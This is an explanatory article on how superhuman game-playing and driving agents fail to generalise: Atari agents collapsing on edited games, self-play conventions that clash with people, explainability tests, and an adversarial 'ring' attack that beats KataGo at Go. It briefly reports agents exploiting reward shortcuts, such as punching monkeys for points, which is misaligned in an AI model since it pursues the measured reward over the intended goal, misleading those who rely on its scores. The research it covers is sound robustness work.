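# Generalisation and interpretability of superhuman game-playing and driving agents

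## Superhuman scores and what they leave untested

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a chess move, a push on a joystick or a turn of a steering wheel. Agents have overtaken the best human players in one game after another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one in March 2016. Other agents outscore people at many Atari video games and at simulated car racing, and some driving systems crash less often than human drivers.

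These results are narrower than the word "superhuman" suggests. Researchers have found agents that fail after a slight change to a game they had mastered, agents whose human partners cannot follow their play, and agents whose users misread the reasons for their actions. Generalisation is how well an agent does in situations not included in its training, and interpretability is how well people can understand the agent.

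### How the agents learn

Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the example of someone who has just moved house and needs a route to the supermarket. They try some streets, note how long each walk takes and come to prefer the turns that led to short walks. Their rule for which way to turn at each corner is a policy. An agent's policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, which maps what the agent observes to an action. Training changes those numbers so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

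Every trip also involves a choice between the best route so far and an untried street. Sticking to the known route is safe but will never lead to a quicker way through the park. A simple rule for agents is to take the best known action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. However the agent explores, its reward covers only what the designer included, so if that is only travel time, the best policy may run across the neighbours' lawns.

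Imitation learning trains an agent to copy recorded behaviour instead of experimenting. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers collect situations in which people acted, together with the action each person took, and train a network to predict the action. This needs no reward, but the recordings give little guidance for situations that people rarely got into.

A board-game program with search plays out possible continuations before each move, estimates how good the resulting positions are and picks a move accordingly. The number of positions it examines is its count of search visits, and more visits make it play better. The same network may lose to professionals with few visits and beat all of them with many, so a claim about a program's strength should state the visit count.

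In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. As Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the opponents improve as the agent does, and training can run from random play to skilled play on simulated experience alone. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and played better.

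### What the score measures

A superhuman agent scores higher than the best person on a defined measure under defined conditions, though looser usage only requires it to score higher than a typical person. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale that rates a system as "competent" if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" if it outperforms more than 90%, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. On that scale, AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but below competent at every other task.

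Atari research shows how much hangs on the choice of human. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the usual formula, which dates from the 2015 agent DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play from the screen image:

score in % = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

The human baseline for these scores is one professional games tester. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so an agent that averages 300 points has a human-normalised score of 100 × (300 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,036%. Researchers still use these reference values, for instance in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

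Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents with the human world record in each of 58 games instead of with a human tester. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%, and the median score of Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, is about 200%. When the world record is 100%, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2%, and it beats the record in two games. Time limits could explain part of the gap, since record-holders play for hours and the standard evaluation stopped at 30 minutes. But under the stricter test conditions that Toromanoff and colleagues recommend, removing the limit raised Rainbow's median only from 2.6% to 2.8%, and the number of records it beat from one to three. These results are for 2019 agents, but the choice of human baseline affects such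 scores for any agent.

The score is also an average, so it can hide rare disasters. Even an accurate average on the training task doesn't show how the agent performs when the task changes or when an opponent searches for its weaknesses, whether an unfamiliar person can work with it, or whether an observer can predict or explain its actions.

### A changed task

A zero-shot test puts an agent on a new task, or with a new opponent or partner, without further training. It can expose a shortcut, which is a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. For example, a newcomer to a town might learn to turn left at a parked red van. This works until the van leaves, and no number of successful trips before then would reveal the problem.

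Atari agents can have an extreme version of this fault. The standard Atari simulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore reach a high score by replaying a memorised sequence of presses without responding to the screen, and the score alone does not distinguish it from an agent that does respond. To fix this, Toromanoff and colleagues make the simulator randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This drastically alters the scores of an algorithm that relies on memorised sequences but does not harm DQN, which learned to react to the screen.

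### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is another example, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. A player who picks each option with probability one third averages 0 against every opponent. An opponent who always plays paper can exploit a player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a round.

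When both players use the even mixture they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, state what this guarantees. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to anyone, even to an opponent who plays the best possible reply to it. (Where one seat has an advantage, the average runs over both seats.)

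Trained agents only approximate such a strategy. An agent's exploitability is how much worse it would do on average against a perfect counter-strategy than equilibrium play would. It is 0 for the even mixture above and 0.25 for the player who favours rock. Researchers can compute exploitability in small games but not in full-sized chess or Go, where a long run of victories shows only that no opponent so far has found the right counter-strategy. Schmid and colleagues prove that their program converges to perfect play, but only as computing power and network capacity grow, and no actual program reaches that limit.

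Self-play may also fail to settle on a stable strategy. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. The equilibrium is to show each side half the time. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that an agent which always trains against its latest copy never reaches this equilibrium, because it keeps learning to counter its own latest habit and its play oscillates. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, notes that self-play can cycle in this way in games with hidden information, and that opponents can then easily exploit the resulting agent. Even in Go, where both players see the whole board, amateurs have learned to beat programs that outplay professionals.

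### An unfamiliar human partner

Two drivers approach each other on a road without markings. Each keeps left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) sets out the payoffs in this form:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

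Suppose two oncoming drivers each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a driver who switched alone would score 0. An agent training by self-play might, by chance, keep left 55% of the time early on. Against a copy of itself, left then earns 0.55 on average and right earns 0.45, so training makes left more likely. This raises the reward for left further, until the agent always keeps left. It then scores 1, the maximum, with itself, but 0 with people who keep right. If it had happened to favour right early on, it would have reached the same training score and also scored 1 with those people.

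A choice like this is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if everyone uses it. The zero-sum guarantee doesn't help here because it covers only games in which the players' interests are opposed. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) points out that in other games, two self-play agents that differ only in their random starting conditions can do far worse together than each does with copies of itself.

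An agent that assumes perfect play can do better than it expected when it first meets human opponents, but far worse when it first meets human partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks a branch where it expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect partner and heads for the branch worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst result available. Self-trained agents have failed in this way with human partners in kitchen and card games.

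The split between left and right also appears in experiments. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten agents together on a grid of roads, with 1 point for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent placed with nine others that followed the opposite convention earned much less than it did with its own group. In another of their games, a speaker had 20 symbols available to name three landmarks for a listener, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. Speakers and listeners that had trained separately could not communicate.

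Their remedy was to add a few observations of the group the agent would later join, and to reward the agent during self-play for matching those observations. In the traffic game, 20 observed actions were enough to steer training to the right side of the road, though far too few to learn driving by imitation alone. Later work often trains a policy on human data, called a human anchor, and then penalises a second policy for departing from it during training or search.

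*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from different training runs in every combination and found that they did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. This is good evidence that, in this setting, the agents don't rely on fragile conventions shared only within a run. It is weaker evidence about how they would do with human drivers, because all the runs could share a habit that people lack.

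An agent is human-compatible if it can act well with or around people who were not part of its training. For driving, Cornelisse and colleagues describe this as the ability to "blend in" with human traffic. They warn that an agent whose only goal is to arrive safely may learn to do so in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. An agent is human-like if its behaviour resembles that of people, errors included. A human-like agent need not be human-level. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) observes that a system that errs in the way people err can be human-like even if it is less accurate than they are. A car that keeps right and never drifts or brakes late is compatible with human traffic without being much like a human driver, and other road users might prefer it to a human-like policy that copies the average driver, late braking included.

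### Predicting and explaining the agent

Interpretability covers both a researcher's understanding of an agent's network and a user's ability to predict its behaviour, and an agent can offer one without the other. A researcher could understand the left-keeping agent by finding the network activity that encodes the side of the road, while a pedestrian could understand it by watching three cars go past. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability" in its narrow sense for explanations addressed to scientists and "explainability" for those addressed to ordinary people. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, similarly distinguish an expert's offline inspection of an agent from behaviour that matches what an observer expects.

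Researchers often use probes, small models trained to detect a concept, such as "the king is in check", in a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Testing whether the agent uses it requires a further experiment, for example altering the activity and seeing whether the move changes.

A natural way to test whether an explanation helps users is to check whether it helps them predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They measured how well people predicted several models' outputs before and after seeing explanations, collecting more than 2,100 responses. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the best quality ratings from users but did not clearly improve their predictions. A convincing explanation may therefore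 not help users understand the model, and it may not be faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that actually produced the action. Simpler models do not always solve these problems. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that a linear model, which is little more than a weighted sum, can be more opaque than a deep network if the quantities it adds up are convoluted.

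Another approach is to change the behaviour so that it needs less explaining. Persiani and Hellström trained agents, each with a preferred colour, to cross tunnels of coloured cells, then added a bonus for actions that would help an observer infer that colour. The observer was a statistical model, so the results do not show how well people would infer it. As the weight on the bonus rose from 0 to 5, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the share of tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. A weight of 0.5 gave most of the gain, with a score of 0.44, and lowered the completion rate by three percentage points.

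## Atari agents on easier versions of their own games

Agents have outscored professional human testers in every game of the standard Atari set, but each was tested on the game it had trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of those games, most of them easier than the originals. Every agent's average score fell, and in some games the agents did no better than random play. People who played games with the same kinds of changes mostly scored higher than they had on the originals.

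Researchers showed in 2018 that DQN agents do badly in harder modes of the games they were trained on. But people struggle with harder modes too, and an agent could understand a game yet lack the extra skill a harder mode requires. If an agent fails when the game is made easier, difficulty can't be the reason, and the likely cause is what it learned in training. This inference holds only if the altered game really is easier, which is clearer in some cases than in others.

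### Editing a game while it runs

The code of the Atari games is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues could not rewrite it and instead change the console's working memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold the positions, speeds and colours that make up the current state of play. Once a researcher knows which byte stores the speed of a ball, a small program can read or overwrite that byte between frames, and the game continues from the new value. The edits take almost no computing time.

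The resulting collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations. Some only change how things look, for example by turning the player's boxer red, while others change the gameplay. In Freeway the player steers a chicken across a ten-lane road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo the player guides a mother kangaroo to her joey, and one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. In Space Invaders the protective shields move one or three pixels to the right, which a player might not notice.

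### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one, and a simple fixed program controls the other, moving it down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore always a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's will usually hit the ball and collect the same reward as an agent that watches the ball itself, so training doesn't favour either habit.

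To separate the two habits, Blüml and colleagues made a variation called LazyEnemy. Their program reads the byte that stores the ball's horizontal speed. While the value is positive, which means the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program keeps writing the opponent's old vertical position back into memory. The opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball. The ball moves as before, so the change does not disadvantage a player who watches it.

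A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. Against the normal opponent, DQN averaged 19 and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 18. Both averaged −15 against the frozen opponent. The exception was IMPALA, an agent with a larger network that learns from many copies of the game at once. It scored only 9 against the normal opponent but still scored 6 against the frozen one.

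Earlier explanations of Pong agents were misleading. They relied on importance maps, which colour each part of the screen according to how strongly it influences the network's output. Blüml and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by Delfosse and others, argue that the agent used the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. Maps of PPO agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they correctly identified the opponent's paddle as important, but they could not show what the agent used it for. A viewer would naturally conclude from them that the agent follows the ball and watches its opponent, as a person would.

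The frozen paddle is strong evidence for the shortcut but leaves some doubt, because the agent never saw a motionless opponent in training, and unfamiliarity alone could disrupt the network. Hiding the opponent also lowers scores, which fits either explanation. Recording where the agent moves would be a sharper test. If it infers the ball's height from the opponent, it should drift to the height of the frozen paddle, whereas an agent that fails only because the scene is unfamiliar need not.

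### Two ways to turn scores into percentages

In Pong, random play earns −20.7 and the professional tester earned 14.6, so DQN's 19 points give a human-normalised score of

100 × (19 − (−20.7)) / (14.6 − (−20.7)) = 100 × 39.7 / 35.3 ≈ 112%

and its −15 against the frozen opponent comes to about 16%. By this measure DQN is better than the tester in one version of Pong and close to random in the other.

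Blüml and colleagues also needed to compare agents with ordinary people, who start from very different levels of skill. For that they measure how far each player's score changes, after subtracting what random play earns in each version:

change in % = 100 × [(new score − random play in new version) − (old score − random play in old version)] / |old score − random play in old version|

In the study's own runs, random play scored −20.62 in both versions of Pong. DQN's margin over random play fell 86%, from 39.62 points in the original to 5.62 in the variation. IMPALA's margin fell 10%. The human participants' average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, which increased their margin over random play by 55%.

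The formula compares each player only with itself, so a 55% rise does not mean that people became good at Pong. They still lost heavily, scoring −12.2, not far from the −15 of the agents that collapsed. The study is evidence that people carry over what they have learned, but it does not show that they outplay the agents in general.

### Results across the games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with one to four variations each. The appendix and a caption both give 32 variations in total, but the text gives 30. Six of the agents learn from screen pixels: DQN, three of its successors, PPO and IMPALA. Each of these trained for 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The tests randomly repeated some actions, so no agent could rely on a memorised sequence.

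This table gives average scores in the original game and then in the variation, for some of the games that people also played:

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway, cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
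| Space Invaders, shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Some changes in appearance sharply lowered scores, while others did no harm. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, PPO scored 391 in the original game, 413 when all the bricks were red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were red. In a recoloured version of the flying game River Raid, DQN's score fell from 14,030 to 439, below the 1,476 that random play earned in the same version. In the shooting game StarGunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies no longer moved.

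IMPALA stands out because its average across the variations stayed above the professional testers' level. However, it lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 variations that people also played. The average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of results, so a few complete failures need not lower it. The comparison also favours IMPALA, because the testers' scores come from the original games. Nobody measured what a professional tester would score with the cars stopped or the monkeys gone.

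It is unclear why IMPALA held up better than the others. Blüml and colleagues credit its architecture in one passage and its training method in another, but they ran no experiment to separate the two. They write in the main text that PPO used the small standard network, but describe an IMPALA-style one in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference, because PPO did badly with a similar one.

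### How people coped

The human players came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research. Of the 160 who finished, the researchers analysed 128, excluding people who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. (One passage gives 134 instead of 128.) Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They earned £7 and up to £3 more for good scores. Blüml and colleagues avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any game on first sight.

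People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and by a large amount in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player's getaway car, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which has a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired by then, or had learned safe routes that did not exist in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people overfit too. The measured change in Ms. Pac-Man was −37% for people, −90% for DQN and −98% for PPO.

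With only eight or nine people per game, some of the rises are uncertain. The rise in Kangaroo is clear, but in Boxing and Space Invaders the ranges of plausible averages overlap heavily. Everyone also played the variation last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, so part of any rise may come from practice.

### How far the comparison reaches

The largest difference between the human and agent tests is that only the people could learn during theirs. An agent's network stayed fixed while it played the variation. A person had fifteen minutes to notice what was different and try things out, and the reported score covers that whole period. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that a zero-shot test and a test after further training are separate measurements. The HackAtari results are zero-shot, so they do not show whether the agents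 could recover after brief retraining. Such a recovery would matter to someone who can retrain an agent, but it would not help someone whose agent meets the change in use.

People also had knowledge that no agent had. They know that a parked car will not run them over, and they can read. An example page from the study explains the rules of Freeway and tells the player that all the cars have stopped. The agents had trained only with moving cars, so waiting in front of a car had always worked because the car drove on. A policy that waits for a gap could stay at a parked car for the rest of the game, which may be why four of the six pixel agents scored almost nothing.

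Results on Freeway also depend heavily on the exact edit. In another variation, where the cars stop at the edge of the road, PPO scored 39, up from 31 in the original game, while IMPALA dropped to 11. The two variations lead to opposite conclusions about which agent understands the game.

Some variations may not be easier at all. Two police cars in Bank Heist are hardly a simplification, and every pixel agent scored 0. In other games the edit removes both danger and points. Seaquest without enemies leaves nothing to shoot, and random play earns 0 there instead of 70. In Kangaroo, agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. Blüml and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign that the agents' goals differ from ours, but the game does award points for punching monkeys, so the habit was a sound way to earn reward until the monkeys were removed.

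Changes to the scoring can inflate the human results as well. In Asterix, human scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384 when the character became Obelix, but random play's scores also rose, from 219 to 2,063, so points were easier to get. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when only two pins stood, but the formula gives a 57% drop because random play outscored IMPALA in both versions. Bowling is one of the ten games in which IMPALA is counted as losing more than half its score.

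Even a change of colour may make a game harder or easier for an agent. The PPO agents receive greyscale images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so a red boxer appears to them as a different shade of grey, perhaps one that stands out less from the ring.

These objections weaken the comparison in particular games, but a few results survive all of them. Freezing the opponent in Pong removes no points and adds no danger. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels barely alters the game, yet DQN's score fell by nearly nine tenths. Recolouring the boxers does not change how they fight. In cases like these the agent's skill depended on a detail that a person would have ignored, although the cause is clear only for Pong. The study's broad title is harder to defend, and its first footnote narrows "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simpler versions of a task.

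### Agents that work with objects

If an agent depends on irrelevant details of the image, one remedy is to give its policy a simpler input. Object-based agents convert the screen into a list of objects with their positions and sizes, or into a simplified picture in which plain shapes stand for the objects. The policy can be a neural network or something that people can read, such as a set of logical rules or a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. SCoBots, the most robust of the object-based agents that Blüml and colleagues tested, use decision trees.

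Replacing the objects with plain masks does deal with colour changes. An agent that received these masks scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its boxer was red, and its score in Breakout fell only from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball were red. SCoBots lost about 20% of their human-normalised score overall, the smallest drop in the study, and less than 30% on nine of the 15 variations that people played.

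The mask-based agent coped badly with some changes to gameplay, scoring 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys, Freeway without traffic and Seaquest without enemies. An agent given a list of objects still has to learn which ones matter and why. In Pong the opponent's paddle is on that list, so an object-based policy can also learn to use it as a shortcut, as Delfosse and colleagues found with symbolic agents. If the policy is a readable tree, a person can find the question that uses the paddle and remove that input. The shortcut affected the mask-based agent less, and it scored 12 against the frozen opponent.

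Object-based agents also need more human work, because somebody has to define or extract the objects for each type of game. This is a drawback, since the appeal of DQN and its successors was that the same method could learn any Atari game from the screen.

Another remedy is to train agents on varied versions of a game. Procgen, a set of 16 simple games, generates new levels automatically, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Developers could likewise train on HackAtari's variations. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents might then overfit to the variations, and the benchmark would lose its value as a test. But they think an agent trained only on the original game that could handle enough variations would probably have learned the real task.

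### Games the agent has never played

HackAtari leaves most of each game intact. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, has long argued for a tougher standard, because designers can fit an agent to one game, which makes playing it well weak evidence of general ability. The General Video Game AI competition, which he helped to organise, therefore tested programs on games that the programs' designers had not seen.

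Much of the apparent generality in game-playing AI is in the training method rather than the trained agent. DreamerV3 learns more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings, but Luo and colleagues point out that it learns a separate policy for each. Others have tried to use one trained network across games, as with Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which follows instructions in many commercial 3D games. An agent can still succeed in a game held out from training by using shared skills, such as walking around and picking things up, without working out unfamiliar rules. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 training configurations in which early training on varied games helped broadly, apparently by teaching the model the controls, while later training improved performance only on the training games and similar ones.

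General-purpose AI models that take in text and images offer another route, since they bring knowledge from outside games. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on 100 games in *AI GAMESTORE*. A language model wrote simplified JavaScript versions of popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, and people then played and corrected these versions. Each of 106 participants played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. The AI models were too slow to play live, so the game paused every second while the model chose its actions for the next second.

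The best model's geometric mean score was 8.5% of the median human score. Very low scores pull a geometric mean down much more than an ordinary average. For example, a model that scored 20% on 65 games and the minimum of 1% on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 7% and an ordinary average of about 13%. The real results were roughly like this. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 of the games and scored 10 to 30% of the human level on most of the rest, although they beat the median player on a few easy games. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

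The strongest models in that test, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are now well out of date. Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People with no instructions solved all 135 games. The best AI models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

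The organisers score each level by dividing the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1% on that level. One that takes 26% more on every level would score about 63% overall.

By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the same kind of memory (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the separate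 competition for programs that run offline, the winning team, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%.

Unlike the Atari agents, Astra wrote down the rules of each game as it discovered them, in a compressed shorthand of its own, and planned with those rules. A Pong agent cannot revise its policy when the opponent freezes, but a model that works out the rules as it plays can notice the change.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* described tests that gave some reason to ask this. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than an older model, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs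 Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the test can't confirm it.

ARC-AGI-3 also waits for the player to act, unlike most video games. Luo and colleagues tested models on 60 tasks in six types of game, and GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds for each response. When the games paused for it, it beat a smaller, faster model in five of the six types. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100, while the faster model averaged 13.5. Designers have begun to combine the two kinds of model, using a slow one to choose goals and a fast one to handle the controls. A computer-controlled teammate in the online shooter PUBG works this way.

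## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

HackAtari's variations change the game itself, but a Go program can fail under the standard rules, because its opponent can steer play into positions that were rare in its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained to do this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won nearly every game. Amateurs can beat the attacker, and people who studied its method have beaten several top programs without computer help.

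### Stones, liberties and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group is then removed from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

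A group becomes safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, so a good player leaves it on the board and plays elsewhere. If two groups without eyes have trapped each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is lost.

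David Wu, a programmer and Go player, published KataGo in 2019. Its network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning, which guide its search. In self-play, the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, and its better predictions make the search stronger.

Without search, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits a move. KataGo has stayed ahead of human players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI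 in an even game". Shin lost the first game and won the other two, but was still not confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). News reports of the match describe careful territorial play and a fight in the centre, not the trick described below.

### The cyclic attack

The attacker places a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save its ring by capturing the small group, which has few liberties and no good defence. Instead it plays elsewhere, often with the slightly slack moves that strong programs make when far ahead, as *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, and the loss of so many stones decides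 the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, and in some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges the ring in all of them, looking further ahead helps only once the search reaches the capture.

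### How the attacker learned it

Wang and colleagues wanted to expose a particular weakness in KataGo, which a program that was simply better at Go would not do. They trained the attacker's network from scratch on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's own moves for learning. During its search, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. The attacker therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but it did not need access to the network's weights.

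An attacker that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

The first weakness the attacker found was a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains stray enemy stones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's areas, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the attacker found the ring.

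The ring attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, although Tseng and colleagues later put the share at 10%.

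The research team also let the public play the attacker on an online Go server, where novices beat it. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No single strength rating can describe this loop. Wang and colleagues take the loop to show that the attacker wins by exploiting one specific flaw in KataGo.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's flaw. With no further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to novices should win almost no games against programs this strong.

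Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on the server. Pelrine even won a game after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a professional to beat any opponent. Other players have since used rings to beat the top programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

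### Whether the attack is a fair test

One can object that any player would lose to an opponent trained specifically against them. Go is too complex to play perfectly, so every player has weaknesses. A human champion might also do badly if researchers could freeze the champion's mind, play against it for thousands of computer-days and keep the strategies that worked. KataGo was frozen and could not adapt between games, whereas a person who had lost one ring of stones would watch for the next.

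Nobody has run that experiment on a person, so nobody knows how many such weaknesses a champion has. The nature of the mistake is better evidence. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur who took over from KataGo in time would almost always avoid the loss by capturing the group inside the ring. The defence is also easy to explain to a novice. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that ring-shaped groups can confuse people at first, but that people usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it.

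Tseng and colleagues use this comparison to define human-robustness. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game at which an all-knowing observer could hand the program's decisions to an ordinarily skilled person and reliably get a much better result. The person must choose the better moves on purpose and without hindsight, but the observer decides when to hand over, so the person need not guess when the program is about to go wrong. KataGo is not human-robust, even when the person taking over is an amateur.

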